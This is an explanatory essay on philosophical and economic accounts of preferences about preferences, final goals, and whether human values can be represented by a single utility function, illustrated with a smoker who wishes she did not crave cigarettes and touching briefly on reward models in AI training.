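# Higher-order preferences, final goals, and whether human values fit a utility function

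## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A preference is someone's ranking of one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. Most preferences are about things in the world, but people also have preferences about their own preferences, and they want many things only because those things help them get something else. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have all tried to work out how these wants fit together. Economists often represent a person's preferences as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers. There is a long-running dispute about whether people's wants are orderly enough for that. The dispute now also matters to engineers who train AI systems on human judgements, because they have to assume something about what produces those judgements.

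A smoker who delivers post on foot wants a cigarette most evenings and lights one. She also wishes she didn't want it. This is more than wishing she didn't smoke, because if every shop in town ran out of cigarettes, she would stop smoking but still have the craving. She also cares about her health, partly because her round has a lot of stairs and she will lose her job if she can no longer climb them, but she would want to be healthy with or without the job.

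She prefers smoking to not smoking, and she would also prefer not to have that preference. She could regret this second preference too, if she came to think it was only guilt she had picked up from her mother. It is not obvious how many levels people's preferences have, or whether the higher levels are real preferences or just something grammar lets us say.

A postal worker climbs the stairs to deliver the post, delivers the post for the wages, and needs the wages for the rent. Every such chain of goals may end at something wanted for its own sake, as health seems to be, or some chains may loop back on themselves.

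Could one stable function describe everything she wants? It would have to rank an evening with a cigarette against an evening without one, rank her wages against the health of her lungs, and give the same rankings on Friday night as on Monday morning.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A person could have preferences on four levels that all agree, and fit a utility function. Another could have only first-order preferences and still not fit one, because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with a single final goal might replace it every year.

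### Preferences, desires, goals and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it relates two things, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to one thing at a time. "She prefers smoking" is therefore short for "she prefers smoking to something else", usually to not smoking.

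Economists commonly take X and Y to be bundles of goods, such as certain amounts of cigarettes and bread. Most philosophers take them to be propositions or, loosely speaking, states of affairs, such as her smoking tonight or her not smoking tonight. States of affairs suit this subject better because, unlike bundles of goods, they can include a person's having a certain preference.

A preference can also compare options in one respect or in all respects together. The smoker ranks the cigarette first for calm and taste, and last for her lungs. Philosophers call these partial preferences and call her overall ranking her total preference. "I enjoy cigarettes but I fear for my lungs" expresses two conflicting partial preferences about smoking. This can be mistaken for a conflict between levels, but it includes no second-order preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that economists always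 mean total preferences. Erik Angner disputes this in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), and he denies that economics needs an explicit definition of the sort Hausman wants. Preferences about preferences are harder to study without such a definition.

A person can desire something without comparing it to an alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a desire is a state of mind that people commonly associate with certain effects on how a person acts, feels and thinks, but philosophers disagree about which of these effects are essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Other philosophers think a person desires what she is disposed to take pleasure in. Still others think she desires what she believes is good, or what appears good to her.

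Whether the same woman counts as desiring cigarettes can depend on which of these theories we use. If she walks to the shop in the rain to buy them but believes there is nothing good about them, she desires them on the action theory but not on the simplest goodness theory. Her wish to be free of the craving is also hard to classify. Some defenders of the action theory use "wish" instead of "desire" for attitudes towards things that no action could bring about, so whether hers counts as a desire may depend on whether she can do anything about what she craves. Philosophers use "pro attitudes" to cover desires, wishes, goals and preferences, and they have not agreed whether these are one mental state or many. The everyday word "want" is about as broad.

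A goal is a state of affairs that a person wants and acts, or plans to act, to bring about. It is a final goal if she wants it for its own sake; writers on AI often say "terminal goal" or "terminal value". It is an instrumental goal if she wants it because it helps her get something else. Instrumental goals depend on beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities, and she may well drop the preference if she stops believing it. The same thing can be both a final and an instrumental goal, as health is for the smoker.

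"Value" is the least precise of the four terms. A person's values are the standards by which she judges what is worth wanting or doing, such as honesty or independence. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) complain that terms like "human values" are notoriously imprecise, and they describe one prominent response in AI research, which is to define values in terms of preferences. Whether that definition is good is part of the dispute, so it is better to start by keeping the two words separate.

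### The order of a preference

A first-order preference ranks actions, things or outcomes. A second-order preference ranks first-order preferences, a third-order preference ranks second-order ones, and so on. "Higher-order preference" and "meta-preference" both mean any preference of the second order or above. Besides the addict who would rather not prefer to smoke, the encyclopedia describes a lazy person who would rather not prefer to avoid work, and a daydreamer who would rather not prefer things that cannot come true.

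A little notation makes the stacking visible. Let S stand for smoking tonight, N for not smoking tonight, and ≻ for "ranks above". The smoker's first-order preference is

S ≻ N

and her second-order preference is

(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N).

In words, she would rather be someone who prefers not smoking than someone who prefers smoking. Each higher order adds another pair of brackets around the previous one. "I prefer being healthy to smoking" is a first-order preference because neither side of it contains a preference. It may sound serious and long-term, but importance doesn't affect a preference's order.

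### Utility functions, and a false friend

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a more preferred option always gets a higher number. If the smoker ranks an evening with friends above an evening alone with a cigarette, and ranks that above an evening alone without one, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking. So do 90, 5 and 0, because only the order of the numbers matters in this simplest kind of utility function. Measuring how much she prefers one evening to another requires further assumptions. A ranking must also meet certain conditions, called the axioms of utility theory, for any utility function to represent it.

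The numbers also don't measure pleasure. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, and assumed people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and that economists should make do with comparisons of more and less. Economists then started from people's preferences instead, and chose the numbers to fit them.

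Economists also use the phrase "higher-order risk preferences", which is unrelated to preferences about preferences. *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) studies two of them, prudence and temperance. A prudent person who must take on a gamble with an average gain of zero would rather face it in circumstances where she is richer than in circumstances where she is poorer. A temperate person who must take on two independent gambles of this kind would rather not face both in the same circumstances. "Order" here refers to derivatives of the utility function, which describe how steeply it rises, how that steepness changes, and so on. Under expected utility theory, risk aversion corresponds to a negative second derivative, prudence to a positive third and temperance to a negative fourth. All three are first-order preferences in the sense defined above, since they rank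 gambles. The shared term can mislead anyone searching the literature, because the paper relates these measures to smoking, drinking and compulsive smartphone use among 658 children and adolescents, but not to whether they want to be rid of a craving.

### Two readings of "preference"

There is an old disagreement about whether a preference is anything in the mind. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) introduces it with an example. Franz leaves his office and buys a cappuccino at Starbucks. An economist explains this by saying that he had a preference to drink coffee and a belief that there was coffee at Starbucks and none in the office. According to behaviourism, this preference and belief are only re-descriptions of patterns in Franz's behaviour, useful for organising what an observer sees. According to mentalism, which Dietrich and List defend, they are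 real features of his psychology, as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Plainer names for the two views are the "choice-based reading" and the "mental reading".

In economics, the choice-based reading goes back at least to 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choice, without appeal to mental states. Much of the later theory of "revealed preference" follows in that spirit. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version in 2008. As Dietrich and List report their position, two economic theories that imply the same choices count as the same theory. Suppose the smoker lights up with regret on one account and contentedly on another, but both accounts imply the same choices, now and in every situation anyone could arrange. By Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, the two accounts are the same economic theory.

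Some views fall between reducing a preference to behaviour and requiring an inner experience. Functionalists, for instance, identify a preference by the role it plays in weighing options and moving someone to act.

The two readings differ on how to interpret what people say about themselves. When the smoker tells a friend "I wish I didn't want these", a behaviourist can treat the sentence as one more piece of behaviour, like her purchases. On the mental reading, it can be a report of her state of mind from the person best placed to give one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both ways of interpreting such statements. The choice between them affects how far a questionnaire can be relied on, and so affects all three questions about the smoker.

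The two readings differ first in what determines how many levels of preference a person has. On the choice-based reading, a second-order preference has to appear in some choice, actual or hypothetical, that would change what she prefers later. Suppose a clinic sells a pill that removes the craving and does nothing else. If she would pay for it, that is her second-order preference. To find a third-order preference, someone would have to offer her a way to change her attitude to the pill, and such an offer is hard to imagine. On the mental reading, she can wish to lose the craving without ever hearing of a pill, and the number of levels depends on which attitudes she can form and maintain.

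Two people can behave the same way but have different final goals. Two postal workers might both give up cigarettes, one to keep her job and the other simply to be healthy. On the choice-based reading, they differ in what they would choose in other circumstances; the first might start smoking again after she retires, for example. On the mental reading, they differ from the first day in why they are quitting.

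The question about a single function also depends on the reading. On the choice-based reading, it is whether a person's choices, across all the occasions studied, fit one ranking. The function summarises those choices and doesn't imply that she calculates anything in her head. On the mental reading, it is whether she has one overall evaluation, lasting from one occasion to the next, that underlies both her choices and her answers. A person can meet either condition without the other. Someone who acts from habit might choose with perfect consistency while hardly evaluating anything, and someone with a clear, settled ranking might act against it when she is tired.

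### Who relies on an answer

Economists and moral philosophers who measure welfare by preferences count a person as better off the more her preferences are satisfied. For the smoker, they must decide which preferences to count. They usually filter her preferences or replace them with the ones she would have after careful thought with full information. Both methods assume that there is a definite set of preferences for the filtering or the thought to reach.

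Theories of personal autonomy rely on the distinction between levels of desire. In a 1971 essay quoted on a Pomona College course page, Harry Frankfurt considered the ability to form second-order desires distinctively human. If people turned out to have few such desires, or to make them up when asked, a theory built on them would need revision.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs of an AI system, and developers train a reward model to give each output a single score that fits those comparisons. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this method and several related ones all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. The assumption leaves open which preferences the function should represent. A system would put cigarettes near the top of the smoker's ranking if it inferred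 the ranking from her shopping, but not if it inferred it from what she tells her doctor. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the preference-based approach as the dominant technical paradigm. It also lists as a widely recognised problem that current methods of fine-tuning language models treat people's preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed.

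## Preferences about one's own preferences

### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Most of the modern discussion goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt wanted to say what makes a creature a person and what makes a person's will free. He thought the capacity for second-order desires explained both, and he saw it as a sign that people can evaluate themselves.

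Frankfurt's terms are easy to mix up. Sider defines them briefly for students in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A person's will is the first-order desire that succeeds in producing action. A second-order volition is a specific kind of second-order desire, wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to understand what it is like to crave an addictive substance. He wants to have the craving, perhaps for a while, but he doesn't want to take the drug, so he has a second-order desire without the matching volition. Someone who wants to want to concentrate on her work, and who wants that desire to be the one that moves her, does have a second-order volition. Unlike the doctor, who may have no craving at all, she must already have some desire to concentrate, since a desire she lacks can't move her.

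Frankfurt's best-known cases are three addicts who all crave a drug and all take it. The unwilling addict also has a desire to refrain and wants that desire to prevail, but it doesn't. The willing addict is content with the craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no second-order volitions. He may be torn between taking the drug and refraining, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. A wanton can deliberate carefully about how to get what he wants, but he never asks whether his desires are worth having.

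Freedom of action is roughly being able to do what one wants to do, and freedom of the will is, by analogy, being able to want what one wants to want. According to the course page *Frankfurt's Theory*, the unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will because the desire that moves her is not the one she wants to be moved by, and she cannot change that. The wanton also lacks it, because he has no volitions for his will to match. Frankfurt denies that the willing addict's will is free, because the craving would move him to take the drug whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt still holds that the addict takes the drug of his own free will and can be responsible for taking it.

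None of this is a theory of what the addicts ought to do. Frankfurt added that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance, so someone could consistently want her cruellest desire to be the one she acts on.

### From desires to rankings

Richard Jeffrey turned the idea into notation in 1974, in "Preference among Preferences". Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits him with the first formal illustration of the heavy smoker. Jeffrey had already built a decision theory in which people rank propositions, such as "I smoke tonight". With his "pref" in place of the earlier ≻, the smoker's second-order preference is

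(N pref S) pref (S pref N).

The formula is legitimate because "N pref S" is itself a proposition, true of some people and false of others. She can rank its being true of her against its being false, as she can with any other proposition. The formula is also consistent with her first-order preference for smoking, because it ranks preferences she could have rather than the options of smoking and not smoking. If it were simply "N pref S", she would rank each option above the other, which is incoherent.

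The philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo has argued that this notation can't capture the unwilling addict. From assumptions he considers plausible, he concludes that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. This is intuitive if a preference's only effect is to steer her towards S or towards N. If she now ranks S higher, she should also rank the preference that steers her towards S higher. The smoker can reply that her cravings also interrupt her sleep and cost her money, and she may dislike being someone who has them. Jeffrey's notation is coherent for her as long as she cares about some such effect, or about the preference in its own right.

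Amartya Sen arrived at rankings of preference rankings by criticising, in *Rational Fools* (1977), the assumption that people pursue their self-interest in every act. He contrasts sympathy, where someone else's suffering makes a person feel worse herself, with commitment, where she acts for the other person's sake even though an available alternative would have left her better off. Economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe her actual choices. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen asks whether one ordering can do all of this, and concludes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

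Sen's alternative was a richer structure that includes meta-rankings, or rankings of whole rankings. Suppose the smoker can spend her break smoking, chewing gum or doing neither. Ignoring ties, she can order these options in six ways. One ordering matches her behaviour, another might match her welfare, and a third her idea of what she should do. A meta-ranking orders some or all of the six. Jeffrey's formula compares two opposite preferences between a single pair of options, whereas Sen's device compares complete orderings, so it can rank her principles above her welfare, and her welfare above her habits, as guides to action. Sen left open how much weight the meta-ranking should have when she acts. Ji also objects that what Sen formalised was technically a first-order preference over numbers representing how moral an outcome is.

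### Ji's model of the act of choosing

Economics can include preferences about preferences only if something observable counts as evidence of them. Ji therefore defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. On this definition, someone prefers to rank option x above option y if she would rather freely choose x over y than freely choose y over x.

Ji's model has two characters. Bob chooses an option x from a menu A, and Amy judges that choice, written (x, A), without caring what he ends up with. They can be two people, such as a parent and child, or one person taking two points of view. Amy's judgements obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory and an extra one that Ji names Relativity: for any two menus, she values some choice from the first exactly as much as some choice from the second. If Relativity failed, there would be two menus such that she valued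 every choice from one above every choice from the other, and she would be caring about what was on offer instead of about Bob's preferences.

From these axioms Ji derives a formula for the value of a choice:

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v scores options by the ranking Amy thinks Bob should ideally have, and r(A) is a reference option on the menu against which she judges him. For example, an investor wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when he could have had $30. The investor prefers the first candidate, even though the second ended up with more. If v is measured in dollars, the first choice has a value of 10 minus a number between 0 and 10, which can't be negative, while the second has a value of 20 minus a number between 20 and 30, which can't be positive. When a menu has only one option, that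 option is its own reference and the value is zero, because choosing it reveals no preference.

The same formula applies to the smoker, using made-up scores of 5 for going without and 1 for a cigarette. If she judges herself against the best available option, going without has a value of 0 and smoking has a value of −4. Ji interprets negative values as guilt or disappointment and positive ones as pride, so the smoker can feel guilty but never proud, and she might prefer a shop that sells no cigarettes. If she judges herself against the worst option, going without has a value of 4 and smoking has a value of 0. She can now feel proud, and has a reason to want cigarettes within reach.

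Ji's main result concerns people whose reference point depends on the available options. A man dividing money between himself and a stranger expects himself to be selfish but wishes he preferred fairness, so he can take pride in choosing a fair split over a selfish one. If he is also offered a third split that gives both of them more than either of those, choosing it requires no fairness, and he may lose that pride. If the extra money is small, he could be worse off than if the third split had not been offered.

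The formula also helps explain why second-order preferences are hard to detect. If the menu never changes, v(r(A)) is a constant, and Amy ranks Bob's choices as she would if she cared only about outcomes. A first-order preference can therefore explain all the choices of a smoker who always chooses between the same two things. Ji thinks earlier writers became sceptical because they concentrated on binary cases like the smoker's.

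The philosopher Sören Halldén, whose older proposal Ji generalises, measured the value of a preference by how far apart its two options are. In his thought experiment, a patient likes orange juice best, then grape juice, then water, then petrol. Brain surgery will take away either his ability to tell the juices apart or his ability to tell water from petrol, and the surgeon asks which he would rather keep. He keeps his preference for water over petrol, though he likes both juices more than water. This shows that people can have sensible views about which of their preferences matter. But the patient would be keeping a preference he already has, so he doesn't face the smoker's kind of conflict.

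Ji's paper is theoretical. In the most direct test it proposes, a person sees how each candidate chose in an earlier game, then chooses who will divide a sum of money with him. He ranks the candidates' preferences, but only because he wants the money. The test would therefore show how people rank others' preferences when they stand to gain, which may not carry over to how they regard their own.

Another drawback of the behavioural definition is that it ignores whether an unwanted desire persists. Ji distinguishes second-order preferences from second-order desires, which concern a state of mind, and gives the example of a killer who has decided not to kill but still wishes he had no desire to. If the smoker leaves the packet on the table every night, she behaves as if she preferred not smoking. In Ji's sense she then has the preference she wanted, even though the craving she wanted to lose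 may be as strong as ever. Ji's notion is therefore closer to Frankfurt's second-order volitions, which are about which desire a person acts on, than to his second-order desires in general.

### What resembles a second-order preference

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson argued against Frankfurt that self-evaluation begins with judgements about what is worth doing, not with second-order desires. He distinguished wanting something from valuing it, which is judging that it is good or worth pursuing. A person deciding what to do usually asks which course of action is most worthwhile, which is a question about the world, rather than which of her desires she would like to be effective. The judgement "Smoking is a bad way to spend an evening" mentions no desire, so on Watson's account a smoker can condemn her habit without any second-order attitude. She may well then wish she didn't want to smoke,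 as a result of that judgement.

A person's higher-order desires can also conflict with their considered judgement. In an example from A. C. W. Bethel, a man wants a Porsche and has a second-order desire not to want such things. On reflection he sides with his desire for the Porsche and concludes that he ought to get rid of the second-order desire, because it is spoiling his fun. Alfred Mele likewise argued in 1992 that higher-order desires are not decisive evaluative judgements.

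People can also easily mistake a first-order preference about later consequences for a second-order preference. Ji describes Mele's case of a person who resists a piece of cake. Two first-order desires, one for cake and one for something the cake would set back, are enough to explain what she does without a higher-order desire about her appetite. The two explanations differ in whether she wants to change her appetite itself or only its consequences. If a new recipe let her eat all the cake she liked with no effect on her weight, she would be content to keep wanting cake if she cared only about her weight, but not if she disliked being greedy.

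People often want to have or lose a preference because of its consequences. The smoker may want to lose her craving only because it leads her to smoke and smoking ruins lungs. Her preference is still second-order, since it is about whether to have the craving, but it is instrumental and would disappear if someone invented a harmless cigarette.

A belief about what one ought to want is a third thing. The smoker's doctor may have convinced her that a sensible person wouldn't want cigarettes, but she can accept this and do nothing about it. If the clinic's pill from the earlier example were free and her only reason for refusing it was that she didn't care to take it, it would be hard to say she had much of a second-order preference. "I shouldn't want these" could express either the belief or the preference, so it is difficult to distinguish the two with a questionnaire.

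### Reflex and reflection

Liu and co-authors have tried to connect these ideas to psychology by arguing that first-order preferences are reflexive and second-order preferences are reflective. They use "reflex" to mean a tendency to act without deliberation. It can be visceral, like a craving, or a more sophisticated preference that has become habitual. A workaholic who always prefers to work probably developed that preference because she valued hard work, but now she doesn't think about it. Reflection takes values and beliefs into account. The two levels can conflict, as when someone feels like spending her whole pay cheque but, after thinking about her finances, wishes she preferred to save.

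Liu and co-authors suggest that the distinction between first-order and second-order preferences maps onto dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast, intuitive type and a slow, deliberate one. On their account, self-control is acting on one's second-order preference despite a conflicting first-order one. They don't assume that reflection should always win. People often feel torn between heart and head, and may see both as equally rational. In that case, the co-authors propose comparing the utility of satisfying the reflex with the utility of adhering to the reflection, and following the one with the higher utility.

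Liu's account describes the smoker well, along with many other people who struggle with food, money or their phones. As a general account of the two orders, though, it treats two separate distinctions as one. The order of a preference depends on its object, while whether it is reflexive or reflective depends on how the person came to have it or how it operates. A woman who spends a month comparing pension plans and settles on one has a highly reflective preference that is entirely first-order. The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving could be reflexive, if it is an automatic feeling of guilt that she learned from her mother and has never examined. The account has no obvious place for either preference. Third-order preferences, and the third-order judgements that the psychologist Keith Stanovich discusses, raise a similar difficulty, because the account has only two kinds of processing to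 assign to the levels.

Liu's definition of self-control also has an odd consequence, though some philosophers would accept it. Mele wrote about a young man, Bruce, who agrees to take part in a crime but loses his nerve and leaves before it begins. Ji cites the story as a reminder that self-control doesn't always serve morality, since Bruce may have failed to control his fear. On Liu's definition, if Bruce wished on reflection that he weren't so reluctant, he would have shown self-control by going through with the crime.

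The proposal to compare utilities also assumes that one scale can measure both a craving and a preference formed on reflection. If such a scale exists, reflection has no special standing, because a strong enough craving can outweigh it.

### Does the higher level have authority?

Many people feel that when the smoker's two levels disagree, the upper one should decide. The claim that second-order preferences override first-order ones can be set out like this:

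1. If a person prefers X to Y, she has a reason to pursue X instead of Y.
2. A second-order preference is her assessment of a first-order preference.
3. If she assesses a first-order preference and would rather have the opposite one, the opposite one should govern what she does.
4. The smoker prefers smoking, and would rather prefer not smoking.
5. So she should not smoke.

On this view, higher-order preferences have absolute priority over lower-order ones, as the first letter of a word has over the second in a dictionary. However strong the craving gets, it can only break ties. Mele mentioned the possibility of a decision theory that works this way, but it is hard to see how he could combine it with his own view that higher-order desires are not decisive judgements.

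Watson and Bethel give us reason to doubt the second premise. The man with the Porsche has a second-order preference that he himself thinks he should drop, so we can't explain the authority of second-order preferences by saying that they are always careful verdicts. Watson argued against Frankfurt that second-order volitions are simply more desires, and that bringing them into a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". If we trust them because a still higher desire approves of them, someone can ask why we should trust that desire.

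Donald Bruckner argued against the overriding view in *Acta Analytica* in 2011. In one of his examples, Kara has a second-order preference to prefer spending now to saving now. Suppose she actually prefers saving. The third premise then implies that she should spend, merely because she would like to prefer spending. Few people would advise her to do so. The smoker's case makes the premise look more plausible than it is, because the smoker's higher-order preference happens to favour the prudent choice.

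Bruckner himself holds that second-order preferences have a role in prescribing or evaluating only actions that help to change or maintain first-order preferences, not actions aimed at ordinary ends. The reasoning behind such a view is that a preference gives a person a reason to bring about the thing she prefers. Kara's second-order preference is to have a certain first-order preference, so she has a reason to do things that would give her that preference, such as spending time with free-spending friends, but no reason yet to spend. Similarly, if someone wishes she liked opera, that wish gives her a reason to buy a ticket only if listening will train her taste.

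He also rejects the weaker claim that a second-order preference adds weight to the first-order preference it favours without overriding the other. The opera case also counts against this claim, because if someone is going to dislike the evening, wishing she liked opera doesn't make it any more worth having.

Bruckner concludes that second-order preferences belong in the same ordering as everything else a person cares about. For the smoker, that ordering would rank combinations of what she does and what she prefers. One plausible version, from best to worst, is:

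- not smoking, and preferring not to smoke
- smoking, and preferring to smoke
- not smoking, while preferring to smoke
- smoking, while preferring not to smoke

While she has the craving, only the second and third combinations are available, and she ranks smoking higher. If someone offers her the pill, the first combination becomes available, and she should take the pill. Her preferences are consistent, and neither level of preference overrides the other. She could instead rank the third combination above the second, but then, given the craving, she would prefer overall not to smoke, and her apparent first-order preference for smoking would be only a partial one.

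For addicts, the dispute may matter less in practice than it appears to. Smoking tonight helps keep a smoker's craving alive tomorrow, so even on Bruckner's view her second-order preference counts against it. How much it counts depends on how much one cigarette affects the craving. The two views still disagree about a smoker who will take the pill that removes her craving in the morning. On the overriding view, she should not smoke a last cigarette tonight, but on Bruckner's view her wish to lose the craving is no objection, because the cigarette won't prolong it.

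The philosopher Luc Bovens objected that Kara's second-order preference is only provisional, because it isn't what she would prefer about her preferences after taking everything into account. A defender of the overriding view could limit it to second-order preferences that do take everything into account. Bruckner agrees that Kara's preference has little force, but he would rather distinguish a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective evaluative judgement about a first-order preference. He is right to insist on this distinction, because any authority would then come from the judgement, not from the preference being second-order.

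## How many levels of preference people hold

If the smoker came to see her wish to lose the craving as only guilt, and wanted to be rid of that wish too, she would have a third-order preference. How many levels people have depends on what we count.

There is no limit to the number of levels a person can put into words. With S for smoking tonight and N for not smoking tonight, a smoker who is glad that she wants to lose her craving has the third-order preference

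[(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)] ≻ [(S ≻ N) ≻ (N ≻ S)].

Someone with a third-order preference about smoking would rather be a person who wants to prefer not smoking than a person who wants to prefer smoking. Written out in full, this preference contains four first-order preferences. Each further order doubles that number, so a sixth-order preference contains 32. This growth is easy to miss in English because each order adds only another "want to". Anyone can say "I want to want to want to want to stop", but few people could explain what would make the sentence true of them.

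The number of levels a person can keep in mind is smaller, and depends on her memory and attention. The number of levels at which she has preferences can differ from this, because she may understand a question about her third-order preferences but have no view on it, or hold a preference without having it in mind. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, notes that people can have beliefs and aversions they are never aware of, if these best explain what they do, think and fail to think of. For example, a smoker who says she is glad she wants to quit, but never notices the clinic's posters she regularly passes, may be less glad than she says.

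Some levels of a person's preferences may make no difference to what she does. She might have a third-order preference for years and never face a choice that depends on it.

### Why stop at the second level?

Frankfurt gave second-order volitions a special role but did not limit people to two orders of desire. Watson's *Free Agency* quotes him as writing that only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" keep someone from forming desires of ever higher orders.

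Watson's objection that second-order volitions are just more desires applies to higher orders too. He suggested that a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires. The smoker might wish she didn't want cigarettes, also wish she were a carefree woman who enjoys them, and not care which wish is fulfilled. Adding a third level doesn't help, because she could be just as indifferent about her third-order desires.

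If every level of preference needed approval from the one above, a person would have either infinitely many levels or a top level without approval. This is a problem about the authority of preferences, and it doesn't establish how many levels of preference anyone has.

Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying herself decisively with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, and she has no further question to ask. He thought it relatively unimportant whether we say that the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires or that it makes further questions pointless. But the choice matters a great deal for counting levels, since a decisive person has infinitely many on the first description and may have only two on the second. The second is easier to believe, because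 the extra desires would explain nothing about her that the commitment doesn't already explain.

Watson replied that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary, and that if commitment is what matters, it need not involve higher orders at all. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects that nobody can just decide whether questions remain. Anything unresolved about the smoker's wish to quit will still be unresolved after she makes up her mind. Piper also points out that lacking the stamina to examine a desire doesn't give it authority.

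Frankfurt tried again in "Identification and Wholeheartedness". As Rostbøll (2004) reconstructs the argument in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, Frankfurt compares a person examining her desires to someone checking a sum. She could repeat the calculation forever, but at some point she accepts the result without reservation, because she expects any further accurate check to confirm it. Frankfurt argued that stopping there isn't arbitrary, because she has no conflict or doubt left.

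This deals with the complaint about fatigue, since nobody thinks a cashier must keep counting the till forever. But the till contains a certain amount of money whatever the cashier believes, so a third count could prove her wrong. It is less clear what the smoker could be wrong about when she reviews her wish to quit. If she could be wrong about whether quitting is worthwhile, then the authority seems to come from a judgement about what is worth doing, as Watson thought. If there is nothing for her to be wrong about, further reviews can't confirm anything.

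People can also make decisions that they aren't satisfied with. According to Rostbøll, Frankfurt saw this difficulty and gave up the idea that identification is a kind of decision. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he instead required the person to be satisfied with her higher-order desire. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) quotes him as saying that satisfaction consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" the condition of one's whole mind. The smoker only needs to have no interest in changing her wish to quit. She doesn't need to approve of it or believe anything about it. Since satisfaction involves no further attitude that could be questioned, the regress stops.

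Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's solution gives up too much, because a person with no interest in changing her desires looks much like a wanton. He thinks we also need to know how she came to be satisfied. Peeters, drawing on David Velleman, adds that depression or boredom could produce the same lack of interest. A smoker too miserable to care about her lungs or her cravings might then count as wholehearted. Frankfurt said the absence of interest must not be "wantonly unselfconscious", but Peeters doubts that Frankfurt can explain the difference without bringing back another higher-order attitude.

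*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that critics who fault Frankfurt for lacking normative foundations often miss his aim, which was to ask how people avoid being passive in their caring. Scanlon thinks Frankfurt's subject changed over 25 years, from when a desire counts as a person's own for moral appraisal to what makes a mind healthy. Satisfaction seems better suited to the second subject. A woman at peace with her wish to quit is better off in one respect than a woman who keeps fighting it, whether or not the wish has any authority.

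If satisfaction can end the series at the second order, the regress gives us no reason to think that people have third-order preferences. Whether they do is a question for psychology.

### Stanovich's estimate

The psychologist Keith Stanovich agrees that people could construct higher-order desires without end, but he suspects that their powers of representation set a limit. In his book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, he cites a 1988 work by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin and writes that "three levels above seems a realistic limit for most people in the nonsocial domain". The forum post *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces the passage.

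Stanovich presents this as an estimate and describes no experiment that measured it. The estimate is also ambiguous, because he may mean three levels above a first-order preference, for a total of four, or he may be counting loosely and mean that people get as far as the third order, for a total of three. His wording fits four levels better, but his example stops at a third-order judgement.

On either count, he is estimating what people can represent, which they may not do in practice. Forming a second-order preference requires what psychologists call metarepresentation, which is thinking about one's own thoughts or desires. The abstract of an earlier paper by Stanovich, *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), similarly separates the abilities this involves from the motive to criticise one's own desires. A smoker could be able to evaluate her desire to smoke but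 never feel the urge to do so.

Stanovich limits his estimate to the nonsocial domain, and people do seem able to follow many nested mental states when they think about each other. Someone watching a soap opera may easily see that Anna hopes Ben believes that Carla wants to leave. A test could measure how many such levels a viewer can follow, but the characters' different names and motives help the viewer tell the levels apart, whereas the smoker's levels are all her own and all about cigarettes. If she scored high, that would be indirect evidence that she could form a third-order preference, but no evidence that she has one.

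### John the smoker

Stanovich gives the example of John, who prefers to smoke but wishes he preferred not to. In one version, John also prefers this second-order preference to his first-order preference for smoking. Stanovich says this third-order judgement ratifies the second-order preference, and he presumes it adds to the pressure on John to change his first-order preference, for example by joining a programme for quitting, seeing his doctor or staying out of smoky bars.

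In the other version, John prefers smoking more than he prefers his wish to prefer not smoking, so at the third level he does not endorse that wish. Stanovich suspects that John would then take no strong steps to quit, and might slowly stop believing that he ought to want anything different, which would leave his preferences at all three levels in favour of smoking.

Stanovich uses Robert Nozick's term "rational integration" for this agreement between levels. John can reach it by losing the craving or by no longer minding it, so integration doesn't show that he has chosen well, though it may make his choices steadier. Stanovich argues that struggling to integrate the levels can make people's first-order preferences less stable, so that their choices depend more on how the options are presented. If he is right, higher-order preferences can affect behaviour before they change a craving. But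 fatigue and inattention can also make choices erratic, so a smoker who chooses erratically doesn't necessarily have a second-order preference.

John's judgement is also not quite a third-order preference in the sense used here, because it ranks a second-order preference against a first-order one:

[(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)] ≻ (S ≻ N).

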